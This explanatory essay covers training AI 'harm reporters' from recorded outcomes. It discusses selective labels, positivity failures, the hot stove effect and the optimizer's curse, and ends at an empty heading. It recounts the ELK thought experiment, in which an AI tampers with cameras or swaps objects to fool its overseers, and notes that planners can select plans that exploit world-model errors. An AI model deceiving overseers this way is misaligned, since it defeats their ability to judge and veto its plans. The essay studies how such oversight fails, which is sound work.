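# How an AI agent's own choices distort the outcome labels used to train predictors of harm

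## What is a harm reporter, and why train it on what actually happened?

A harm reporter is a component of an AI system that estimates, before a plan is carried out, how likely the plan is to cause harm. It works inside a model-based agent, which predicts the consequences of many possible plans and picks one whose predicted consequences score well. The reporter reads the agent's internal state, which contains its predictions about the plan, and outputs a probability of harm. The agent's supervisors can use this estimate when deciding whether to let the plan go ahead.

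A reporter learns from labelled examples. One way to label a plan is to ask people whether it looks dangerous. Another is to run it and record whether it did damage. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued since at least 2021 that human judgement is a poor source of labels for this job. Recorded outcomes seem like the natural solution, but how well they work depends on how the records are produced, which both the agent and its supervisors influence.

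### From prediction to veto

The *world model* is the learned part of the agent that predicts what will follow from a plan. Many recent world models in robotics compress camera images into a long list of numbers and predict how that list, rather than the images, will change under a given sequence of actions. The list is the *latent state*, the world model's internal representation of a situation or a predicted future.

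A planner uses these predictions to rank plans. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), for example, the planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. This kind of search finds plans that score well, including some that score well only because the predictions are wrong. The paper's experiments showed that a longer search can produce plans that score well under the world model but fail in the simulator.

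The *reporter* then reads the latent state for the chosen plan and outputs a probability of harm. Finally, human *overseers* approve the plan, veto it or add a safeguard.

A reporter can report only what the world model represents. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system whose internal state loses the position of an obstacle, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. No reporter could recover the obstacle's position from that state. Reporters are meant for cases where the world model represents a danger that the people in charge cannot see.

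Small harm reporters already work on robots. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes one for a two-armed robot that picks up cups, boxes, pencils and towels. Half a second before the gripper closes, a world model uses the exact movements the robot is about to make to predict the latent state half a second after it closes. A simple classifier turns the predicted state into a probability that the grasp will fail, and the robot stops if that probability is above a set threshold. The classifier learned from roughly 250 labelled grasp attempts for each task. In 50 live trials with the cup, it flagged 22 of the 25 grasps that failed and 2 of the 25 that succeeded. A version that used the present state instead of the predicted one separated failures from successes less well on all four tasks, so predicting the later state helped.

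Zheng and colleagues had to let the flagged grasps go ahead to find out whether they would fail. The robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then finished the movement. Fumbling a cup does little harm, but running the same check on a plan that might do serious damage would risk that damage.

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information about failure a world model contains when nobody has trained it for that purpose. The study left a pretrained robotic world model unchanged and trained only a readout of 33,985 parameters on whether each run had ended in failure. Across seven tasks, on runs held out from training, the readout scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 86% of the time. The model's latent state already contained the information, and a very small readout could extract most of it.

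### The SmartVault

Anyone can see a failed grasp, but a plan whose harm isn't visible is a harder case. The standard vocabulary for that case comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center. In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. No human can operate the actuators well enough, so an AI does. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for action sequences whose videos should be rated highly.

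Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly have gotten these videos right without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the camera would stop showing the real room. They attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is trained on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people are confident of the answers. They hope it will still answer correctly in hard cases.

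Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* states what the world model represents as true. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives its location in human terms, such as in the vault, in the robber's pack, or out of the country. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, reasons from them as a person would, and states the conclusion. This also gets the training answers right, so a human simulator doesn't need any aim to please or deceive anybody.

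The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two scenarios. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same image. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both scenarios, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

Collecting more labels from human judgement cannot make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator. A person who looks at the visible evidence V gives it a label, h(V). The human simulator computes h(V), so it matches every label, while the direct translator matches the labels only where people judge correctly. If people always judge correctly, both reporters have the same loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise), and which one training finds will depend on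 things like which is simpler to compute. If people sometimes err, the human simulator has the lower loss. Adding cameras enlarges V but doesn't change the argument. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* makes this point even for cameras whose footage the world model never trains on, because a human simulator could also predict their readings and answer as a person who had seen everything would.

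*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. It starts from the fact that feedback in training can depend only on what the evaluator observes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method treats all equally capable agents alike, then training may produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty and get every one right, yet the trained system may still have learned to predict the engineer's labels. This would show up only on code with a bug that the engineer would miss. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

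### The case for outcome labels

Christiano and colleagues concluded that "we'd be in better shape" with a ground-truth label in place of a human judgement. If the training data include plans that would fool a person watching, and the labels still record what really happened, the human simulator gets those plans wrong and the direct translator gets them right, so the simulator has a higher loss on them.

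They also warned that no method they could think of for building such a data set would be enough in the worst case. One idea was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick the other observers, and label the results. This fails if the reporter reasons in human terms but more thoroughly than any observer, because it can work through every trick the operator might have had in mind. Outcome labels aren't limited by human understanding, as the operator's labels are. If a thief removes the diamond by a method no physicist could follow, the pedestal is still empty, and the label can record that.

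X is a plan together with the latent state that the world model computes for it. The decision D is 1 if the plan runs and 0 if it does not. Y is 1 if running the plan causes harm and 0 if it causes none. When D = 0, nobody observes Y. The report r(X) is a number between 0 and 1. An *outcome label* is a record of Y made after the plan has run.

Training on outcome labels adjusts r to keep a loss small. A common choice is the log loss, which for a single plan is −log r(X) if harm occurred and −log(1 − r(X)) if it did not. Take a group of plans that the reporter cannot distinguish, and let p be the fraction of labelled plans in the group that ended in harm. The average loss on the group is

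−p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r).

Its derivative with respect to r is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero at r = p. The best report is therefore the frequency of harm among the labelled plans, which is the probability we want if those plans resemble the ones we care about.

From here on, we assume that once a plan has run, the record of whether it caused harm is correct. This is a strong assumption for a very capable agent. The Alignment Research Center describes an agent that covertly builds tiny machines, which replace the objects in a room with copies good enough to pass almost any test. It also points out that an experiment an AI proposes to reveal tampering could itself do the tampering. We assume correct records so that we can focus on the difficulties that would remain even with them.

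### A thousand plans

An invented numerical example makes those difficulties easier to follow, and later calculations use the same plans. An agent proposes 1,000 plans. Some carry a visible warning sign, such as a request for unusually wide access to other systems. Some have a hidden flaw, which the world model represents in the latent state but the overseers cannot see. The table shows baseline risks, meaning the probability of harm if the plan runs and nobody acts on the report.

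| Kind of plan | Number of plans | Baseline risk | Expected harms if all run | Overseers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign, no hidden flaw | 640 | 1.25% | 8 | Run |
| Hidden flaw only | 160 | 25% | 40 | Run |
| Warning sign only | 160 | 30% | 48 | Veto |
| Warning sign and hidden flaw | 40 | 60% | 24 | Veto |
| All plans | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | |

The overseers veto every plan with a warning sign and run the rest. This rule is sensible given what they can see, because the 200 vetoed plans would have caused 72 harms (36%), while the 800 that run cause 48 (6%). (The example treats expected numbers as actual ones.) The rule also violates positivity, the condition that every kind of plan has some chance of running, because plans with a warning sign never run.

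A direct translator would report the four baseline risks in the table. A human simulator has no access to the flaw, so if it imitates overseers who know the averages well, it would report 6% for every plan without a warning sign and 36% for every plan with one.

Among the plans that run, outcome labels work as Christiano and colleagues hoped. If the overseers had supplied the labels, all 800 plans would be labeled "acceptable", and the data would contain no trace of the flaw. With outcome labels, 40 of the 48 harms fall on the 160 flawed plans. Harm follows one in four flawed plans and one in 80 sound plans, and a reporter has to detect the flaw from the latent state to match both rates.

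Such labels have two problems, missing outcomes and altered outcomes. The 200 vetoed plans leave no record of harm or safety, so the reporter gets no evidence about the plans that the overseers thought most dangerous. And when overseers respond to a warning by adding a safeguard, they may prevent the harm, so that a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

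## What does a reporter learn if only executed plans have outcomes?

A reporter trained on the outcomes of executed plans learns how often harm follows when the overseers have let a plan run. The plans they stopped may be quite different. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because labels exist only for cases where an earlier decision went one way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases the defendant, and judges don't release people at random.

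A reporter trained on outcome labels learns to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that a plan will cause harm given that the overseers have already looked at it and let it through. Someone deciding whether to run a plan needs P(Y = 1 | X), which does not condition on the overseers' approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) distinguishes between these two probabilities.

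Some missing labels can be recovered later. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only if someone accepts the case. A patient who never had a test either has the disease or doesn't, and a doctor could still find out. A refused loan has no repayment record to look up. Vetoed plans are like refused loans, because Y is the harm that would have followed if the agent had carried out the plan, and no later inspection can reveal it.

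How much damage the missing labels do depends on how the overseers choose.

### When reweighting works

Suppose the overseers decide using only features in X, plus chance, and that positivity holds, so every kind of plan sometimes runs. In the example of the thousand plans, both conditions hold if the overseers run all 800 plans without a warning sign and a randomly chosen quarter of the 200 plans with one. Of these 50 extra plans, 40 have only the sign and cause 12 harms, and 10 also have the hidden flaw and cause 6. The record now holds 850 plans and 66 harms, a rate of 7.8%. The true rate across all 1,000 plans is 12%.

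Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimate by counting each labelled plan 1/P(D = 1 | X) times. Plans without the sign always run, so each counts once, while those with the sign run one time in four, so each counts four times. The weighted record has 800 + 4 × 50 = 1,000 plans and 48 + 4 × 18 = 120 harms, a harm rate of 12%.

The same thing works for the training loss. Write e(X) for P(D = 1 | X) and ℓ for the loss on a plan. Among plans with a given X, a fraction e(X) run, so the average weighted loss is

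E[D ℓ / e(X) | X] = e(X) E[ℓ | X, D = 1] / e(X) = E[ℓ | X, D = 1].

If the decision depended only on X and chance, the plans that ran at each value of X are a random sample of all plans with that value, and the right-hand side equals E[ℓ | X]. Averaging over X then gives the loss on all plans, including the vetoed ones.

The weights make no difference to a sufficiently flexible reporter with enough data. Such a reporter can give each of the four kinds of plan its own number, and the harm rate among labelled plans of each kind is correct without weighting. The weights matter when the reporter has to give different kinds of plan the same number, because they determine how much each kind affects that number.

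They also get unreliable when the chance of running is small. If only one in a hundred of the 200 plans with the sign ran, the record would contain about two, each counted a hundred times. The estimated number of harms would then be 0, 100 or 200, when the truth is 72. Statisticians therefore often ask for *strict overlap*, meaning that the chance of getting a label never falls below some fixed positive number.

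### When the overseers know more than the record

Now suppose the overseers use information that is missing from X. The 160 plans with only the warning sign have a baseline risk of 30%. Half of them touch databases with a working backup and have a risk of 10%. The other half touch databases whose backup has failed and have a risk of 50%. That makes 8 + 40 = 48 harms, as before. Neither the plan nor the latent state contains information about which backups work, but the overseers know this, so they run the 80 plans with a working backup and veto the rest.

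The record then shows 80 plans and 8 harms. Half of the plans with this X ran, so positivity holds and each labelled plan gets a weight of 2. But the weighted total is 16 harms in 160 plans, which is still 10%. Weighting assumes that the plans that ran are representative of the vetoed plans with the same X, and here they are not. The mistake can't be detected from the record, because overseers who picked 80 plans at random from a group with a true risk of 10% would have produced the same record.

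D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such unrecorded information "intangibles" and says it prevents unbiased estimates of unobserved outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers when selection depends only on recorded features and strict overlap holds, but only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information.

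A harm reporter's latent state can contain a great deal that a bail algorithm's court file doesn't, and a richer X makes it less likely that the overseers relied on something unrecorded. But it also makes positivity harder to satisfy, because the more completely X captures the overseers' reasons, the closer e(X) gets to 0 or 1. Adding the state of the backups to X removes the bias in the example, but every plan with the sign and a failed backup then has no chance of running.

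### When a rule vetoes every plan of one kind

In the original example, the overseers veto every plan with a warning sign. For those plans e(X) = 0, so the weight 1/e(X) is undefined, and none of them has an outcome label to weight.

A small reporter shows what happens in training. Let F be 1 if the plan has the hidden flaw and S be 1 if it has the warning sign, and let the reporter compute

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + bF + cS.

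Among the 800 labelled plans S is always 0, so c is always multiplied by zero and changing it has no effect on the loss. Training can still find the a and b that give the correct risks of 1.25% and 25%. With c = 0 the reporter predicts 160 × 1.25% + 40 × 25% = 12 harms among the vetoed plans, with c = 5 about 144, and with c = −5 about 0.1. The true number is 72, but all three versions fit the labels equally well.

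The data don't determine c, so something else has to. If training starts at c = 0, c stays there, because the slope of the loss with respect to c is zero. A penalty on large parameters, which is common in practice, also pushes c to zero. A reporter that ignores the sign is therefore a natural result of training, and its average estimate for the vetoed plans is 6%, the same as the rate among the plans that ran. A large network reading a latent state would be less predictable. It might raise its estimate for a good reason, because plans with the sign resemble harmful plans in its training data, but it might also respond to a misleading resemblance.

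Positivity often fails in the human cases too. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. They argue that we should expect positivity to fail under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never get a label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues experimented with records of 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014. The data show whether authorities placed a child outside the home within 730 days, but only for referrals that call workers chose to investigate. The researchers also built an artificial version of the data, in which they set every case with an estimated chance of investigation of 90% or less to "not investigated" and "no placement", so that the workers were always right to leave those cases alone. A model trained on the remaining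 outcomes did not generalize to the cases the workers had confidently screened out. Tests on labelled cases did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the test included the unlabelled cases with their artificial outcomes.

In the real records, the model trained on outcomes predicted fairly low risk for the cases that workers confidently screened out, so extrapolation doesn't always go wrong. But agreement between the model and the workers is weaker evidence than outcomes would be, because both could be making the same mistake.

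### Replacing the overseers

A lab that looks only at its records might think the reporter with c = 0 is good enough to take over, because the reporter is perfectly calibrated on the 800 plans with outcomes and detects a flaw that the overseers can't see. Suppose the reporter takes over and blocks any plan with a reported risk above 20%.

| Kind of plan | Number of plans | Baseline risk | Reported risk | Harms if overseers decide | Harms if reporter decides |
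|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign, no hidden flaw | 640 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden flaw only | 160 | 25% | 25% | 40 | 0 (blocked) |
| Warning sign only | 160 | 30% | 1.25% | 0 (vetoed) | 48 |
| Warning sign and hidden flaw | 40 | 60% | 25% | 0 (vetoed) | 0 (blocked) |
| All plans | 1,000 | 12% | 6% | 48 | 56 |

In both cases 800 plans run, but harms rise from 48 to 56. The reporter would have forecast 10. Harms rise because the reporter stops the 160 flawed plans that the overseers used to let through but lets through 160 plans with the warning sign, which are slightly more dangerous.

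Checking the reporter against past decisions wouldn't have caught this. D'Amour describes the same asymmetry from his own work on small loans. Repayment data showed whether the algorithm was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but there was no data on loans that the algorithm would have approved and the officers refused. In the example, the record confirms that blocking the 160 flawed plans would have prevented 40 harms, but it contains no outcomes for the 160 plans that the reporter would newly approve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that introducing a predictor amounts to a change of policy, and that the effects of this change don't follow from the predictor's accuracy on past data.

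The same reporter is very useful if the overseers stay. Let them go on vetoing plans with a warning sign, and let the reporter block flawed plans among the rest. Then 640 plans run and 8 cause harm. The reporter is accurate on plans that have passed the overseers' check, and in this arrangement those are the only plans for which anyone relies on it. (All of these figures assume that a plan does the same damage whoever approved it.)

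### How far off can training on accepted cases be?

The error from missing labels has no general limit except those on the model itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that has only two kinds of case. The paper is about models whose use changes the population they predict, but the population stays fixed in this proof, so missing labels are the only source of error.

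In a simple example, people apply for loans. Each applicant has one feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay, so the label y is always 1. The model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and its one parameter θ ranges from 0 to a limit B. The lender accepts an applicant if θx ≥ 0.

With everyone's labels, the average log loss would be

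0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is always positive because σ(θ) is at least one half whenever θ ≥ 0. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half.

Now suppose the lender uses a model with θ above 0. The lender accepts only applicants with x = +1, and all of them repay. The loss on this data is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so training gives θ = B. This is at the opposite end of the allowed range from the best model on full data.

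When B = 5, the retrained model's loss on accepted applicants is about 0.007, compared with 0.69 for the model with θ = 0, so it looks about a hundred times better. But it gives the other 90% of applicants a repayment probability of 0.7%, though all of them would repay, so its loss on the whole population is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the model with θ = 0.

The example is artificial because no allowed value of θ gives both groups a high probability, so even with all the labels the model can do no better than a coin toss. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee but gives little indication of how large the error will usually be. Missing labels can make a model too cautious or too permissive, depending on how it extrapolates. The lender here refuses people who would have repaid, whereas the reporter in the thousand-plan example approves plans that should have stayed blocked.

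### Latent states from before and after the outcome

X includes a latent state, but many world models compute two kinds. Before a plan runs, the model predicts a latent state from the current situation and the planned actions. After the plan runs, the model can infer a latent state from those inputs and the sensor recordings. An outcome label arrives with the recordings, so it is easy to attach the label to the inferred state, but only the predicted state exists when someone has to decide whether to run a new plan.

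Christiano and colleagues set up their reporter this way in an appendix on generative modelling. Their world model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to model observations using a latent state z. One part outputs a distribution p(z | before, action), and another outputs p(z | before, action, after), where "before" and "after" are the observations on either side of the action. Training penalises differences between the two distributions but doesn't make them equal. The reporter trains on states drawn from the second distribution, which depends on "after".

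Of the 160 plans with only the hidden flaw, 40 cause harm. If the later recordings show the damage, the states inferred for those 40 plans will probably contain it. A reporter trained on outcome labels can then get almost zero loss by detecting damage that has already happened, without learning that the flaw is dangerous. In the original example, outcome labels have the advantage of forcing the reporter to detect the flaw, but this depends on attaching them to states computed before the outcome.

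Such a reporter could still work if the world model makes good predictions. For a flawed plan, one in four draws from the predicted distribution should show damage, and averaging the reporter's answers over many draws would give 25%. But if the agent looks only at the most likely future, which shows no damage, the reporter will give a risk near zero. If the world model predicts damage too rarely, the reporter's estimate will be too low by the same proportion.

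Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured how much worse a classifier performs on predicted states than on inferred ones. They trained a world model for a driving simulator and a small classifier to detect obstacles from the inferred latent state. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to states that the world model had predicted without further observations. The table gives the probability that a sequence with an obstacle scores higher than one without; guessing would give 0.5.

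| Latent state | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Inferred from observations | 0.85 |
| Predicted 1 step ahead | 0.79 |
| Predicted 5 steps ahead | 0.77 |
| Predicted 10 steps ahead | 0.74 |
| Predicted 15 steps ahead | 0.71 |

The planner's own warning signal was the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next state. It scored 0.52 at telling obstacle sequences from clear ones, so it gave no useful sign that the information was fading.

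This result comes from one trained model and 200 test sequences. Kwon and colleagues note that the classifier was trained only on inferred states, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format of predicted states rather than from the loss of information about the obstacle. This weakens the result as evidence about the world model, but a reporter trained only on inferred states would face the same unfamiliar format, so the whole drop is relevant to it. Training the reporter on predicted states can fix a format problem, but it can't restore information that the prediction has lost.

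The errors may also tend towards optimism. *Biased Dreams* (2026) compared predicted rewards with the rewards that the same actions earned in the simulator. The predictions were accurate when the world model kept updating its latent states with new observations, but systematically too high when it ran on its own predictions. The paper suggests that predicted states drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where performance in these tasks also seems to be good. The paper measured reward rather than harm, but a world model with this bias would probably show a reporter too few accidents.

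*Perception into Imagination* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It uses the world model to predict the latent states that follow from the actions an agent performed, without looking at later observations, and trains the reward predictor on those predicted states with the recorded rewards. A lab could do the same with harm labels, so that the reporter trains on the kind of state it will read in use. This works only for executed plans, because other plans have no recorded outcomes.

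The plans that matter most may be unlike any that have outcome labels. A plan gets an outcome label only if the agent selects it from the many candidates it scores and the overseers approve it. A stronger agent, or the same agent with a longer search, will select plans that the earlier agent never found. Christiano and colleagues mention that the predictor may have to train on progressively more sophisticated plans. They set the complications aside because they don't expect them to change their argument about human labels. The complications matter more with outcome labels, because the reporter has to evaluate each new round of plans after training only on labels from earlier rounds. Positivity can therefore fail even if the overseers approve every plan, since the earlier agent had no chance of selecting some of the plans its successor will propose.

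## What happens when the reporter's own verdicts decide which plans are run?

In the thousand-plan example, a reporter that ignored the warning sign took over from the overseers, and harms rose from 48 to 56. Retraining corrects this mistake. The reporter let 160 plans with the warning sign run, and 48 of them caused harm, so those outcomes are now in the record. A new reporter trained on both rounds correctly estimates the risk of such plans at 30% and blocks them. If the agent then proposes another thousand plans of the same kinds, 640 run and 8 cause harm.

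The 40 plans with both the warning sign and the hidden flaw never ran in either round. The reporter's formula adds together what it learned about each feature separately, which gives these plans a risk of 92%, but their true risk is 60%. The error doesn't change the decision here, since a plan with a 60% risk should also stay blocked. But the record would look the same if the true risk were 2%, and the lab would be blocking 40 good plans in every thousand without finding out.

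When the reporter passes a plan that is too risky to run, it gives a *false reassurance*. The plan runs and produces a label that can correct the mistake. When the reporter blocks a plan that is safe enough to run, it raises a *false alarm*. The plan doesn't run, so there is no label to correct the mistake.

### Ten trial runs

Suppose a lab lets each new kind of plan run ten times, then blocks for good any kind that caused harm in two or more of the ten. Two in ten is 20%, the limit used before. A kind with true risk p passes this test with probability

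(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9.

For p = 5% this is 91.4%, so the lab wrongly blocks 8.6% of such kinds. For p = 30% it is 14.9%, which is the share of dangerous kinds the lab wrongly allows.

The kinds that passed keep running. After every ten more runs, the lab applies the 20% limit to each kind's whole record.

| Runs so far | Kinds with 5% risk: wrongly blocked | Kinds with 30% risk: still running |
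|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 2.0% |

The right-hand column falls toward zero because the recorded harm rate of a dangerous kind of plan settles near 30% if the lab keeps running it. This correction comes with about three harms for every ten further runs. The middle column can't fall, because a blocked kind has no further runs to correct its record. Ten more runs would have brought the recorded harm rate back below 20% for 86% of the safe kinds that the lab blocked at the first check.

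If the agent has 900 kinds of plan with a 5% risk and 100 with a 30% risk, after forty runs the lab will have blocked about 82 of the low-risk kinds and 98 of the high-risk ones. Nearly half of the blocked kinds are false alarms. Checking the reporter against new outcomes wouldn't reveal this, because all the new outcomes come from the 820 kinds that still run.

The recorded harm rates also become biased, even though every outcome is recorded correctly. After ten runs of each kind of plan with a true risk of 5%, the recorded rates average 5% overall, 21.5% for the kinds that the lab blocked and 3.4% for those that passed. The kinds that passed keep running, and their average rises to about 5%. The blocked kinds stay at 21.5% because they no longer run, so the overall average rises to about 6.4%.

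### The hot stove effect and apple tasting

Denrell and March described this bias in 2001 and called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. People who avoid whatever has gone badly for them keep trying the things they overrate, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

This can happen even when avoidance is only partial. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the learner's draws has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, because the first two payoffs make up 2 of 12 observations when their average is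 positive but 2 of 3 when it isn't. For a reporter, low payoffs correspond to high estimates of harm. The bias fades as observations accumulate, so a lab that runs doubtful plans less often will eventually get the right answer, but a lab that blocks them won't.

Better statistical methods solve only part of the problem. Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner, which accounts for sample size, is unbiased on average across the alternatives it might meet. With normal distributions, though, more than half of such learners still end up with beliefs below the average true value, offset in the average by a minority with beliefs well above it.

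Computer scientists study this situation as learning from one-sided feedback. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called it *apple tasting*, because you find out whether an apple is good by biting into it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) analysed how many mistakes a learner must expect over T cases if it sees the true label only when it predicts 1, which for a reporter means letting the plan run. They found that when some rule available to the learner labels every case correctly, the expected number of mistakes can stay below a constant or grow in proportion to √T or to T. Growth in proportion to √T doesn't occur when the learner sees every label.

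A small example shows where √T comes from. Suppose every kind of plan is harmful except possibly one, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can block everything until a label shows that a blocked plan was safe, so it makes at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it sees no label for a blocked plan, so it has to run some plans that it expects to be harmful. If it runs one in every 100 at random, over 10,000 plans it runs up to about 100 harmful ones, and on average it blocks the safe kind about 100 times before first trying it. Testing less often reduces the number of harmful plans it runs but increases the number of times it blocks the safe kind.

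In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which case to judge next, much as a planner chooses which plan to submit. The learner still gets no feedback on cases it labels 0.

### Why a fixed limit can stay wrong

Retraining may not loosen a reporter that started out too strict. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in simulated lending based on real credit-score data. A hypothetical bank needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. It starts by lending only above a chosen credit score, fits a model to the repayments, and from then on lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model extrapolated so badly to lower scores that the resulting rule was essentially useless, however much data the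 bank collected. Lower starting cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that some learners can't recover if their first rule is too strict. Suppose the first rule refuses every case that the best rule would refuse, and some others. If no update approves a case that the previous rule refused, no later rule can be the best one. This happens with learning algorithms that change a rule only after it makes errors on the training data. A reporter so cautious that every plan it passes turns out harmless has made no errors on the labelled plans, so such an algorithm leaves it unchanged.

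The lender in the example from Valdrighi and colleagues is in this position. Everyone it accepts repays, so further retraining leaves its model unchanged.

Other learners can correct false alarms. A neural network uses the same parameters for many plans, so safe outcomes among the plans that run may lower its estimate of harm for a similar plan that it used to block. If the estimate falls far enough, the plan runs, and its own outcomes show whether it is safe. A false alarm is therefore permanent only if the outcomes of other plans never lower the estimate that far. Whether they do depends on how the reporter extrapolates, which the lab can't check without running blocked plans.

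Permanent blocking can also be the right choice. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers cases that all share one unknown chance of success. A success gains 1 − c, a failure loses c, and a refusal gains nothing and reveals nothing. With c = 0.8, a run breaks even at a 20% risk of failure. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy accepts cases until the estimated chance of success falls below a cutoff, then refuses all further cases. An ideal decision-maker will therefore sometimes block a safe kind of plan forever, because the expected harm of running more of them outweighs the value of learning more.

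But Wei's policy is more lenient than the lab's rule when there is little evidence. After two failures in ten runs, the next run breaks even on average, and a success would show that further runs are worthwhile. The best policy therefore continues where the lab stops. Wei shows that if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance.

### When one harm is too many

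All of these results depend on the assumption that the lab can recover from each harm. If a single harm is irreversible, the label that corrects a false reassurance comes too late to help.

A kind of plan with a 1% risk of irreversible harm per run gets through ten trial runs without incident 90.4% of the time, and through a hundred runs 36.6% of the time. Until the first disaster, its record contains no harm, so a reporter trained on that record alone would put the risk near zero. A false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm here, so it makes sense to block such plans on weak evidence, even though the lab will never learn which of its alarms were false.

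*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) studies planning for a simulated robot in tasks where the first safety violation ends the episode. The planner learns from a fixed set of past data, so it doesn't need dangerous trial runs, but the method assumes that the data already contains both violations and safe behaviour. A simulator can supply as many violations as the designer wants, but a lab can't collect outcome labels for an irreversible harm that hasn't happened.

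### The optimizer's curse

So far the reporter has only had to accept or reject plans. Another error arises when a planner also uses the reporter's estimates to choose among plans. Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 10%, but the reporter mistakenly estimates 5% for five of them and 15% for the other five. Its average estimate is right, but a planner looking for the lowest predicted harm always picks one of the plans rated 5%. Over 1,000 such choices, the reporter forecasts 50 harms, but 100 occur.

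Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to be 0.85 lower than estimated. When the estimates are of harm and the lowest is chosen, it is too low by the same amount on average.

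The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. A simulation error had made its figures too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a corrected table. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time, so a choice can be good even when its forecast is too optimistic.

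Outcome labels help here, because the planner runs the plans whose risk the reporter underestimates. In the example, the plans with an estimate of 5% turn out harmful 10% of the time, and training raises their estimate to 10%. The other five plans stay at 15%, because the planner never picks them. Since training corrects only the underestimates, the average estimate rises from 10% to 12.5%, and a reporter that began with no bias is now too cautious about these plans.

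Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, with larger moves for noisier estimates. In the example this would turn both 5% and 15% into 10%. More generally, there is no curse if the estimates are calibrated (harm follows 5% of the plans with an estimate of 5%, and likewise for every other value) and the planner chooses by them alone. But planners usually choose by predicted reward as well, and both predictions come from the same world model. If the world model fails to predict a plan's danger, the plan may look both rewarding and safe, so the search will tend to find it.

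*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model can have a small average prediction error and still rank policies in the wrong order. Younger adds that an agent planning from a fixed data set gets no new outcomes to correct the errors its search finds.

### Evidence from trained agents

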